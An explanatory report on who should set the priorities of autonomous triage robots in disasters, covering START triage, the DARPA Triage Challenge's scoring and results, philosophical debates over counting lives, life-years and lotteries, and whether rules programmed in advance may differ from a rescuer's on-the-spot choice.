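# Who should set the objectives of autonomous machines that make triage decisions in disasters

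## What triage is and what machines are now asked to do in it

Triage is the sorting of casualties to decide whom to treat or move first when rescuers cannot help everyone at once. Rescuers need it in mass-casualty incidents, such as earthquakes, air crashes or bombings that cause more casualties than the available responders and supplies can handle. Until recently, people did all the sorting by looking at the injured, talking to them and feeling for a pulse. In trials, drones and four-legged robots now do part of it. Someone must set such a machine's priorities beforehand, and engineers, ethicists, social scientists, medics, the public, legislatures and courts all have some claim to do so.

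The protocol that American responders use most is START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment. Staff at Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. It needs no special equipment. Bond (2011), in *START Triage*, lists the four things a rescuer checks: whether the casualty can walk, breathing, circulation, and the ability to follow commands. With the airway step that fuller versions include, the procedure runs like this:

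1. Anyone who can walk away gets a green tag, "minor".
2. If a casualty is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. Someone who still does not breathe gets a black tag. Someone who starts to breathe gets a red one, "immediate", and so does anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute.
3. A missing pulse at the wrist, or a fingertip that takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after a squeeze, also means red.
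4. A casualty who cannot follow a simple command gets red. Whoever is left gets yellow, "delayed".

According to the medical reference site FPnotebook, yellow can mean a wait of up to one hour and green a wait of up to three hours.

The difficult category is black, which covers both the dead and the expectant, people whom rescuers judge unlikely to survive with the resources available and therefore leave until later. A casualty who does not breathe after the rescuer opens the airway might live if a full resuscitation team were available. Under START, the rescuer moves on because resuscitation would take time from people with red tags. Medical Algorithms' *Homebush Triage Standard* instead reserves black for the dead and gives the dying a white tag, with terminal care only.

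START also does not rank people within the red group, so if ten people have red tags and only one surgeon is available, a human still has to choose whom to treat first. It assigns the same tags regardless of how many ambulances are available. These limits are one reason researchers have tried to compute better orderings.

To hand that choice to a machine, someone must put it into numbers, usually with an objective function, a formula that scores each possible action or outcome. The machine then looks for the highest score. One possible score is expected survivors, the sum of the survival probabilities of everyone affected by a choice. Suppose a medic can treat either Ada or Ben. Treatment would raise Ada's chance of survival from 20% to 60%, and Ben's from 50% to 70%. Treating Ada gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 expected survivors and treating Ben gives 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the machine would send the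 medic to Ada, even though Ben would be more likely than Ada to survive with treatment.

A weight is a number that sets how much one consideration counts relative to another. If Ben's survival counted more than twice as much as Ada's, perhaps because he is a child or a nurse who could help others, the same formula would send the medic to Ben. A constraint is a condition the machine may not break even to raise its score, such as a rule against abandoning a patient in mid-treatment. Because no sensor can measure a chance of survival directly, every such formula relies on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the thing that matters. START already uses the pulse at the wrist as a proxy for blood reaching the organs, and that blood flow matters only because of what it implies about the person's prospects.

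### Four tasks a machine can take on

A machine at a disaster may find casualties, assess their injuries, rank them, or commit a scarce resource to one of them. Finding and assessing casualties has more influence on who gets help than it appears to, though people tend to worry about ranking and the allocation of resources.

One tool that could help find people is CLARKE, Texas A&M University software that colour-codes individual buildings by how badly a disaster has damaged them. By November 2026, users from 63 agencies in 14 US states and Puerto Rico had trained on it, according to *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026). CLARKE does not assess people's injuries, but if search crews start with the buildings it marks as worst damaged, its errors and its colour scale affect whom they reach first.

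The order of a search can favour one group without anyone intending it. *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) retells a hypothetical case from Brandão and colleagues in which a drone looks for victims and delivers medicines, returning regularly to a base in the city centre to recharge and reload. The centre is full of university students. The drone's designers told it to find as many people as possible, and it can do this well by starting near its base. But most of the people it finds there will be young and likely to survive anyway, while older people further out wait. The review also quotes Amigoni and Schiaffonati's point that a robot which has detected several victims must report them to rescuers in some order. The literature on these problems is thin. Of 429 papers screened for the review, six dealt with the ethics of rescue robots in any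 depth, and four of those raised fairness.

Assessment involves a similar choice, the alarm threshold. An algorithm that looks for severe bleeding typically produces a probability, and a designer picks the level above which a medic gets an alert. A 50% threshold triggers no alert for a casualty with a 30% chance of severe bleeding, while a 10% threshold sends medics to many people who are not bleeding severely and makes others wait. If missing a bleed is *k* times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold that does least expected harm is 1/(1 + *k*), which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 10% when a miss is nine times worse. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also sets *k*, knowingly or not. No triage protocol mentions search order or alarm thresholds, but where there are few medics, both ration help before any casualty is tagged.

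Most current projects concentrate on assessment. *ATRACT* (2026) describes a battlefield system that uses a drone and wearable sensors to classify soldiers' injuries as low, mild or severe, with a human overseeing the result. The machines have physical limits. A medic will often roll a casualty over and feel along the back for blood. In Tech Briefs' *DARPA Pushes AI Into the Hardest Medical Decisions*, a member of one team acknowledges that its robots do not do this, though whether the back is bleeding is among the most important things to know.

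Ranking casualties is the task closest to what people usually mean by triage. The website of RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, describes a system that "prioritizes which victims need help first". The US In the Moment programme aims to develop software that chooses between casualties as trusted medics would.

A machine commits a resource when it uses something on one person that another then cannot have. Peck (2026) reported in May, in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, on plans for robots that would link up to drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that would assist with trauma surgery and eventually perform it on their own. These capabilities are still ambitions, but every rescue robot already commits a scarce resource in a small way,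 because the time it spends with one casualty is time it does not spend looking for the next.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The first documented use of robots at a disaster site was in 2001, when the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue took them to the ruins of the World Trade Center. The robots came from a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. Interest in triage followed. *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020), a survey, mentions early work by Chang and colleagues on whether robots could take the vital signs that START requires. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, DARPA launched a Robotics Challenge, as Control Design's *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2015) recounts. In the final, 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, according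 to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). That contest tested whether a robot could work at a wrecked site at all. The later DARPA Triage Challenge, which held its three main events in 2024, 2025 and 2026, added the task of comparing one casualty with another.

The September 2024 event was the simplest. On three courses in Perry, Georgia, teams had 20 to 30 minutes to assess simulated casualties from at least a metre away, and DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* notes that they did not yet have to report where each casualty lay. A team could earn twelve points per casualty: four for severe bleeding, four for respiratory distress, two for injuries and two for alertness. Correct answers on bleeding and respiratory distress earned only two points each if they came after the first half of the run, and teams lost no points for wrong answers.

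The work of Team Chiron, from Carnegie Mellon University, which came fourth of eleven, shows how a rule like that affects a design. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) states that the primary objective was to maximise the cumulative score. The robots' cameras and other sensors often failed to produce a reading, so the team added a Bayesian network, a model that infers the likely value of a missing reading from the available ones. Engineers interviewed three experts in emergency medicine and turned their phrases into probabilities. If the experts said that a leg amputation "almost always" causes severe bleeding, for example, the network gives that link a probability between 0.8 and 0.95.

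Across 20 casualties there were 180 fields to fill in. The robots alone filled in 55, 25 of them correctly. With the network they filled in 171, 96 of them correctly, which raised the share of all fields with a right answer from 14% to 53%. Wrong answers also rose, from 30 to 75, but that year's rule did not penalize them. Whether a medic would accept 45 more wrong entries in return for 71 more correct ones depends on which entries they are, and the rule did not account for that.

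In 2025 DARPA introduced penalties. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page gives the points for each casualty report:

| What the machine reports | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +5 | 0 |
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Respiratory distress, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Heart rate, within 5 beats a minute | +1 | 0 |
| Breathing rate, within 3 breaths a minute | +1 | 0 |
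| Injury, for each of four body regions | +1 | −1 |
| Alertness, for each of eyes, speech and movement | +2 | −2 |

A perfect report earned 25 points, with extra points for speed. This scoring amounts to a weighted objective function, in which recognising severe bleeding counted four times as much as getting the heart rate right. A correct answer on severe bleeding earned four points and a wrong one lost two, so a coin toss gained one point on average, and a team did better to guess than to admit ignorance. A machine also lost the same two points for missing a real bleed as for reporting one that wasn't there, although at an actual crash the first mistake can kill and the second sends a medic on an unnecessary walk. The scoring is perhaps reasonable for a contest that compares sensors, but it would be a poor rule to adopt in the field unexamined.

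Teams that year had to run with full autonomy and locate casualties on two courses, a crashed C-130 transport aircraft and a night ambush, amid smoke and darkness. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the results:

| Team | Night ambush | Aircraft crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
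| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |
| Chiron | 181 | 176 | 357 |

Three more teams trailed far behind: AIR TAGS with 143 points, Robotika with 36 and TTT with none.

DART, the team from the research organisation Battelle, clearly won on total score but would have come fourth on the night course alone. RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. The same performances could therefore put either team first, depending on the scoring formula.

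Four teams also took part in a separate exercise with US Army medics, who could follow the casualties that RoboScout's drones had detected on a phone. That exercise was the model for the final, which ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in College Station, Texas. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes two lanes. The first tested components at four "gates": locating casualties within 15 minutes, giving each an initial triage assessment within five, reporting injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, and measuring heart and breathing rates. At the locating gate, earlier finds earned more points and false alarms lost them. Teams that passed the gates at full autonomy went on to the second lane, where they worked with medics for a composite score:

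- 25% for fast and accurate location of casualties by the machines;
- 25% for fast and accurate initial triage by the machines;
- 20% for the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they "expired";
- 15% for accurate evacuation priorities;
- 15% for picking the right people for the first evacuation vehicles.

A further 15 points went to any team whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

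Assuming that each measure runs from 0 to 100, those numbers give a total of 66 to a team whose medics reach 90% of the severely injured in time and which scores 60 on everything else. A team whose medics reach only 60% of them but which scores 75 on everything else totals 72 and wins. The autonomy bonus has an even larger effect, since its 15 points equal the gain from raising the share treated in time by 75 percentage points. DARPA may well have wanted this. A competition to develop autonomous machines has to reward autonomy, and finding people sooner should help medics save more of them, if not in that run then in a later disaster. A rescue service with people under the rubble would have less reason to accept the same scoring weights.

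RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and DART took $500,000 as runner-up, according to DARPA. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were wandering about asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics. DART had won three of the four gate prizes, for locating casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, so the team that did best on those separate tasks was not the one that did best working with medics. DARPA says the grand prize was for "most lives saved" on the teaming lane, although a fifth of the composite score measured whether casualties were treated in time.

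In a parallel contest without robots, teams trained algorithms on hospital data from more than 6,000 trauma cases to predict who would need a life-saving intervention. In the final, according to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, they also had to adjust their recommendations to the medical resources available. Of all the tasks in the three years, this came closest to deciding who goes without treatment.

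Throughout, DARPA, the sponsor, set the scoring and the teams built to it. Its *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) offer competitors guidance on "scoring objectives to inform their development efforts", and its *Data Competition Rules* (2026) give a Chief Judge the final word on scoring. In Chiron's case, medical experts supplied factual judgements about which injuries go together, engineers supplied the numbers and the code, and the agency set the priorities, such as how much a bleed counts relative to a broken arm. The agency's side also included a physician, the programme manager Jeremy Pamplin, who is a retired army colonel. In a DARPA announcement (2025), he gave the purpose as getting limited resources to the right patients "to maximize survival".

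In the robot contest, medics made the treatment decisions, and no machine gave or withheld care. DARPA's stated vision is for algorithms to pick out casualties for urgent hands-on evaluation by medical personnel, and the measure used in the final counted people whom medics had treated. But medics who follow a screen of detected casualties go to the people shown on it, and they did not choose the threshold that determines who appears there.

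People could object to the 20% given to casualties treated in time on two grounds, values and authority. Someone might think the figure should have been 60%, which is a disagreement about how much a person saved today should count against speed, coverage or the independence of the machine. Someone else might accept 20% but question why a military research agency chose it, rather than trauma surgeons, a legislature or the people who live near the market. This report discusses values first because it is difficult to judge who should choose without some idea of what the options are.

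## Which values could decide who is saved first

A robot in a flooding building has time to reach only one of two rooms. Room A holds one person, who has a 90% chance of surviving if reached and could then expect to live another 15 years. Room B holds three people, who each have a 25% chance of surviving if reached and could then expect to live another 50 years. Anyone the robot does not reach will drown.

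Even if every doctor and engineer involved accepts these figures, they could still disagree about where to send the robot. A robot built to save the most lives goes to A, where the expected number of survivors is 0.9, compared with 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 at B. A robot built to save the most years of life goes to B, where the expected gain is 3 × 0.25 × 50 = 37.5 years, compared with 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 at A. Someone who distrusts both methods might want the robot to toss a coin.

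Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that medicine alone cannot settle who should be helped first: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Biomedical facts determine a patient's prognosis, they argue, but deciding what to do about it takes an ethical judgement, even for people who say that help should follow "medical need". Their paper assesses eight principles for allocating organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. Rescuers at a collapsed building lack the medical records that transplant doctors have and the time to compare patients, so a few of the paper's conclusions need adjusting for disasters.

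### Lives or years

The natural answer is to send the robot where it will do the most good, but this leaves open what "the most good" means, as Lockwood (1988) pointed out. It could mean the most expected survivors, with each person counting equally whatever their age, health or job. Persad and colleagues think this principle needs no special justification because every life is valuable, and they like that it spares rescuers from comparing one life with another.

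The weakness of saving the most lives is that it ignores how much each person gains. Persad and colleagues give the example of choosing between one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who could live another 10 each. A rescuer who counts lives would save the three, although they would have only 30 more years between them. Persad and colleagues say the right choice is unclear. A defender of counting lives can reply that each of the four stands to lose all the years they have left.

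A machine could instead maximise life-years, calculated by multiplying each person's chance of survival by the years that person would then live and adding up the results. The argument for this is that a rescue only adds years to a life, so a rescuer should count years. But the total does not show how the years are distributed. Ten extra years for one person count the same as one extra year for each of ten people, and an extra year counts the same for an eighty-year-old as for a twenty-year-old. Persad and colleagues regard the number of years as relevant but think it unjust to maximise them without considering their distribution.

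Health economists often go further and adjust years of life for quality. On a measure the UK's National Health Service uses, ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 years in perfect health. If two people in separate rooms differed only in how well they could walk, a robot maximising adjusted years would go to the better walker. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may reasonably value another year as much as anyone else does. The law in some places may also forbid the criterion.

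Most people probably care about both lives and years, so they have to decide how much weight to give each. If every survivor scores 1, plus a weight *w* for each further year of life, room A scores 0.9 + 13.5*w* and room B scores 0.75 + 37.5*w*. B overtakes A once *w* exceeds 0.15/24, or 1/160, so anyone who thinks a further year of life is worth more than a 160th of a life saved would want the robot to go to B. If lives have lexical priority, the robot goes to A, because years count only when two options tie on expected survivors. Computed probabilities will hardly ever produce a tie, so a second-ranked value would almost never change what the robot did.

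### Whether the numbers should count

Both totals add up what different people stand to gain. Taurek (1977) flatly rejects this in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines owning a supply of a drug that six strangers need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance, even if there were fifty others instead of five.

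Taurek asks anyone who says that five deaths are worse than one, "worse for whom?" The five deaths would be worse for each of the five, and the one death would be worse for the sixth person, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as anyone else's. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But people matter to him because of what they themselves would lose, and those losses belong to separate people. He says the same of pain, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

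Taurek also argues from ownership. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging the five. And if David may put his own life first, then another owner with no special obligation to the five may give the drug to him.

The best-known reply to Taurek is Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). Parfit says David may keep his own drug because the life at stake is his own, but this permission does not extend to a bystander who would lose nothing either way. If it did, a bystander would be free to spare one stranger a minor pain and leave another in agony. Parfit also argues that suffering can be added across people. Fifty headaches can be worse for one person than a migraine, though she never feels all fifty at once. Fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, so a total can be larger without anyone feeling it. Taurek claimed that saving the larger number fails to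 show equal concern for everyone. Parfit answers, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

The reply on ownership seems decisive for a rescue robot, which has no life of its own to put first and no friends among the casualties. The argument about sums is harder to settle, because Taurek could grant that five deaths involve more total loss and still ask why that should matter to David.

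The philosopher T. M. Scanlon looked for a way to favour the larger group without any total, because his moral theory, as Otsuka notes in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, bars any appeal to the combined claims of different people. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, sets out the reasoning with three people:

1. Alan alone needs a medicine that you can easily give him. You must save him.
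2. Bob needs it too, and you can save only one of them. Bob's need balances Alan's, so you may save either.
3. Christine joins Bob, and the medicine will stretch to both of them. If you may still choose Alan, you are deciding just as you would have done without her. Her life matters as much as theirs, so her need must at least break the tie.

Doggett replies that Christine makes a difference even if you may still choose Alan, because anyone who saves Bob must now save her too. Christine might answer that she wants her presence to change the rescue boat's direction. But if a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, she doesn't change the boat's direction under Scanlon's principle either, since it was already going their way. Doggett's logic seems right, and it removes one argument for saving Bob and Christine, but it gives no positive reason to save Alan.

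The flood case is not a tie, because the robot can raise the chance of survival of the person in A by 90 percentage points and that of anyone in B by at most 25. The person in A also has the most to gain in expected years, 13.5 against 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 for each person in B. Room B has more life-years to gain only if the expected years of its three people are added together. So for anyone who counts years, the choice of room depends on Taurek's question of whether gains to different people can be added.

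Taurek would flip a coin between saving one person and saving five, but he accepts that a public rescue service can have a policy of saving the larger number. He describes a Coast Guard captain with the only evacuation ship near an erupting volcano. Many people are at the north end of the island and a handful are at the south. The ship is not the captain's to use as he likes. If the islanders bought it together, they could have agreed beforehand to save the larger number, because none of them knew where he would be and the policy gave each of them the best chance of survival. In Taurek's drug example, where the supply can save either David or five others, someone equally likely to be any of the six would have a five in six chance of survival under a policy of saving the five, and a one in two chance with a coin flip. This justification does not require David to agree that his death would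 be less bad.

In "Should the Numbers Count?", John Taurek accepts a policy of sending a publicly owned rescue ship to the larger group first, but not if a minority live permanently in the south and know that the ship would always go north first. A publicly funded robot is more like this ship than like the privately owned drug in his other example. People who live far from a drone's base in the city centre could make the same complaint as the southerners.

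Taurek limited his argument to choices between entirely separate groups and admitted in a footnote that overlapping groups worried him. *Don’t Count on Taurek* describes Otsuka's argument that refusing to count numbers leads to inconsistent choices when combined with another plausible principle. Robots that search buildings will often face overlapping groups, because two possible routes may share some rooms.

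### Equal chances

A coin toss gives each of the four people in the flood a 50% chance that the robot will come for them, but the person in A then has a 45% chance of surviving and each person in B has a 12.5% chance. To equalise their chances of survival, let *p* be the probability that the robot goes to A. The person there survives with probability 0.9*p* and each person in B with probability 0.25(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.25/1.15, or about 0.217, which gives everyone a 19.6% chance. Alternatively, each person could get one ticket in a draw, so that the robot goes to A a quarter of the time. Doggett attributes a weighted lottery of this sort to the philosopher Jens Timmermann.

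| Rule | Probability of going to A | Survival chance in A | Survival chance of each person in B | Expected survivors | Expected life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0.900 | 13.5 |
| Most life-years | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0.750 | 37.5 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 45% | 12.5% | 0.825 | 25.5 |
| One ticket per person | 25% | 22.5% | 18.75% | 0.788 | 31.5 |
| Equal survival chances | 21.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 0.783 | 32.3 |

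Tossing a coin saves 0.075 fewer people on average than always going to A, which means about one extra death in every 13 such floods. Equalising survival leads to about one extra death in every eight or nine. Both losses are much smaller than in Taurek's example, where the coin saves three people on average instead of five.

John Broome has developed the fullest account of what people get in return for those deaths. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, it starts from claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because it is owed to that person. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims should be satisfied equally. When the good can't be divided, perfect fairness between equal claims would mean giving it to no one, which in the flood would leave all four to drown. A lottery is second best because it gives people equal chances instead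 of equal shares. But fairness is only one part of morality. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Parfit had argued similarly in a footnote, adding that making more depend on luck cannot abolish bad luck.

If fairness can be weighed against other goods, the dispute is over how many lives it is worth. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* defends counting numbers but allows that a coin toss may be right when the groups are very close in size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001. That reasoning supports a lottery more strongly in the flood than in the drug example. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, would use lotteries less. He argues that the fairness of what people actually receive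 should have lexical priority over the fairness of their chances, so that chances count only when outcomes are equally fair.

*We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources* (Fumagalli, 2021) makes a more practical case against lotteries. Fumagalli argues that people's claims to a treatment are rarely equally strong, and that believing all lives are equally worthy does not commit anyone to thinking all claims are equally strong. He also argues that a lottery saves decision-makers little work, because someone must first choose the odds. The flood example supports this second point. Someone would have to choose among its three lotteries before a computer could draw a random number, and although all three treat people equally in some respect, the chance that the robot goes to A is 50%, 25% or 22%, depending on the lottery.

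Lotteries are hard to corrupt and need little information about the people involved, two practical advantages that Persad and colleagues mention. They reject first-come, first-served, which can resemble a natural lottery, because it favours people who are well informed and can travel quickly. The equivalent in a disaster is for a robot to help whoever it finds first. A drone that starts its search near its base does not give people further away an equal chance.

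### The most urgent first

Priority to the most urgent means helping the people who have the worst prospects without help. All four people in the flood will die if the robot does not come, so they are equally urgent by that definition. But rescuers often use "urgent" to mean short of time. Suppose room A will fill in ten minutes and room B in thirty, and the robot can reach both if it starts with A. Starting there gives all four a chance of survival and raises the expected survivors to 0.9 + 0.75 = 1.65. Anyone who wants to save lives will accept urgency in this sense, because it schedules the rescues so that more people can be saved.

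Because the robot in the original case can make only one trip, an earlier deadline in A is no reason to help the person there rather than the three in B. Persad and colleagues reject sickest-first allocation of organs for much the same reason. Sickest-first allocation makes sense if the patient who waits today can have the next organ. Under lasting shortage, though, it gives a liver to someone acutely ill ahead of someone with a slower disease who may end up worse off. It also gives priority to the sickest patients even when they would gain very little.

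Its defenders appeal to the "rule of rescue", which holds that we must try to save people who face imminent death. They add that healthier people may recover unaided or get help later. This defence is stronger in a disaster than on a transplant list, because more crews and ambulances often arrive within hours. START follows the rule of rescue in putting red tags before yellow, but not in how it handles the expectant, who are judged to be beyond saving. Whether that judgement is correct depends on how soon the extra crews arrive.

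### Age, usefulness and desert

Priority to the young is based on the years people have already had, so it can conflict with saving the most life-years. If the person in A is 25 and has an illness that will leave her only 15 more years, while everyone in B is 35, a robot that helps the youngest first goes to A and one that maximises life-years goes to B. The usual argument for favouring the young is that it is fair, because someone who dies at 20 has had far less life than someone who dies at 70 and so has a stronger claim to more.

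Critics call saving the youngest first ageism. Persad and colleagues answer that age differs from sex or race because everyone passes through each stage of life, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds has at some time favoured everyone who is now 65. They find it harder to accept that the principle puts babies before everyone else. They think the death of a 20-year-old woman is worse than that of a two-month-old girl, because the woman has a more developed personality, unfinished projects and years of other people's investment behind her. Their "complete lives system" therefore gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. It avoids putting babies first by adding a further value, since unfinished projects and past investment have nothing to do with who has had the least life.

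Piller shows that the argument over age is hard to settle because it depends on what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim, but if they have a claim only to medical attention when ill, age makes no difference. Although Persad and colleagues cite a public preference for the young, that preference does not establish which claim is right.

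Usefulness to the rescue gives someone priority because others will live if that person does. Persad and colleagues insist that this does not rank a nurse's life above anyone else's, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose one of the three people in B is a paramedic who, if she survives, will save *n* others that day. Going to B then yields 0.75 + 0.25*n* expected survivors, which exceeds 0.9 when *n* is above 0.6. Usefulness in this narrow sense is still a count of lives saved, extended to people outside the two rooms. It may rarely change the decision, because a paramedic who has nearly drowned is unlikely to return to work the same day.

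Giving priority to useful people becomes dangerous when usefulness is defined broadly. From 1961 to 1967 a committee in Seattle chose who would receive scarce kidney dialysis, and its policy favoured parents and churchgoers. Two critics remarked that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure". Peterson, in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, objects on similar grounds to government plans for pandemic vaccine that give too much weight to what people can contribute to society, and he would prefer a lottery. A rule that gives priority only for work needed in the current rescue avoids most of this problem, but someone still has to decide which jobs qualify, and people will press for their own jobs to be included.

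Desert is based on what people have already done. Persad and colleagues, who discuss it as reciprocity, mention organ donors and volunteers in vaccine research who later fall ill. They would give priority only to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses. In a disaster, a firefighter hurt while carrying others out of the flood perhaps has the best claim of this type, because she took the risk for other people's sake. It seems ungrateful to treat her like any other casualty.

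Saving people first because of their good conduct saves no extra lives, and judging what people deserve requires intrusive inquiries that rescuers have no time for. If good conduct counts in one person's favor, it is also hard to keep bad conduct from counting against another. The driver who caused a crash may be among the injured, and a robot that left him until last would be punishing him without a trial. A rescue service could address these worries by giving priority only to people injured during the rescue itself, whom a uniform might be enough to identify. Among soldiers, even this would be hard to distinguish from loyalty to one's own unit.

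### What better evidence could settle

More information would end some disagreements about the two rooms. If the other figures stay fixed, B is the better choice on both expected survivors and years when each person there has more than a 30% chance of survival, and A is better on both when that chance is below 9%. An engineer who counts lives and one who counts years might therefore agree once a sensor shows that the water in B is shallower than they thought. If the true chance is 25%, they will still disagree, however accurate the sensor is.

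Some disputes that sound moral are partly about facts. People who argue over urgency may disagree about whether the robot will have time for a second trip, and people who argue over the paramedic may disagree about whether she could work that day. Age can raise both factual and moral disputes. One person may want it in the formula as a proxy for the chance of survival, and another because young people have had fewer years of life. If the robot had an accurate measure of each casualty's prognosis, only the second person would still want to include age.

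No measurement will show whether a further year counts for more than a 160th of a life, whether one person's gain may be added to another's, or how many deaths are acceptable for the sake of an equal chance. Combining principles does not avoid these questions. The complete lives system combines youth, prognosis, the number of lives, lotteries and, in public health emergencies, usefulness. If the people in B are younger, youth and years of life gained favour B, while the number of expected survivors favours A. Persad and colleagues reject a strict lexical order and want to balance the principles against one another, but they describe their system as "not an algorithm, but a framework" and give no weights, so two people who endorse all of it could still send the robot to different rooms.

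## Whether a rule set in advance differs from a rescuer's choice

A medic who reaches a collapsed school chooses between identified lives, particular children she can see are in danger. An engineer who programs a rescue robot chooses years earlier, for a collapse that may never happen, when the people affected are statistical lives, known only as a risk spread over many people. Even if everyone agreed on what the medic ought to do, they might disagree about whether the engineer ought to program the robot to do the same.

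### What a programmer may do that a medic may not

The simplest view is that he should. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, call this the Reduction to Acts Thesis: you may program a machine to do something in a given situation if, and only if, an impartial person in that situation would be allowed to do it. Whoever programs a triage robot would then only have to ask what a good medic would do. Francis and Karhu think the thesis is false. Their main argument runs as follows:

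1. A robot has no moral duties, so asking what the robot ought to do cannot tell anyone how to program it. Only what people do, in writing the program and sending the robot out, needs justifying.
2. Programming gives the robot a disposition, on which it may act a hundred times or never.
3. The people who set that disposition often do not know who will gain from it and who will lose.
4. If a rule improves everyone's prospects as they stand at that moment, this goes some way to justifying it to each person, including whoever turns out to lose.
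5. Someone who acts later may know who will lose, and cannot offer that person the same justification.
6. So it can be right to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do on the spot.

Their test case has three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, with blood types A, B and AB. All three patients have a disease that will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, the same for all of them. Each form spares the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A medical robot must give a drug to all three or to none. The drug kills the patient who would have lived and cures the other two. A doctor who gave the drug knowing that the disease had taken the form that spares Ali would be killing him to save two people, and most people balk at that. But a programmer who must decide before the disease develops can cut each patient's risk of death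 from two thirds to one third by having the robot give the drug.

One objection is that the programmer knows the drug will kill somebody, and if giving it would be wrong whichever form the disease took, it shouldn't matter that nobody knows the form yet. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining three separate drugs, each of which affects one patient. Ali's drug halves his risk and affects nobody else, so a doctor may give it, just as a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on an unconscious patient whose cancer is more dangerous. The same is true of the drugs for Bianca and Annabelle. Giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the single drug, and it is hard to see which step in this argument is wrong.

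Triage seldom involves killing anyone, so the case needs adapting. Suppose a robot comes upon one of three trapped people at random and starts pressing on a wound. It then detects the other two, close together, who will die unless it goes to them at once, but the first person will die if it leaves. Many people would think it wrong for a medic to walk away from a patient she is treating. Yet before anyone knows whom the robot will find first, a rule that it should leave gives each of the three a two in three chance of survival, while a rule that it should stay gives each only one in three. A constraint against abandoning a patient might therefore be right for medics and wrong for robots. This difference mostly disappears in the more common decision about whom to approach first, because on most views a medic who heads for the larger group does nothing wrong either.

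The philosopher Johann Frick denies that a machine can create such a gap. His Decomposition Test divides a rule into the steps that carry it out and requires each step, including any a machine performs, to be justifiable to everyone when it happens. The robot's departure fails the test because, by then, one particular person will die as a result. Frick supports the test with an example in which a hundred children have paraplegia, and an automatic process would pick ten by lottery, kill them in medical experiments and use the results to cure the other ninety. Starting the process would be wrong even if the gamble were in every child's interest beforehand. According to Frick, this is because nobody could justify the killings to the ten once the lottery had picked them.

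Francis and Karhu reply with a variant in which a button instantly kills ten children at random and doctors then study the bodies. No identified child bears a burden at any stage, so the variant should pass Frick's test, yet it seems just as wrong. They conclude that the wrong lies in killing children to use their bodies. But a machine that kills ten children at random has to pick them first, if only for a millisecond, so Frick could say that the killing fails his test after all. Their first premise supports a stronger objection. If only human acts need justifying, and no human acts at the moment the robot leaves, there is nothing at that moment for the test to rule out.

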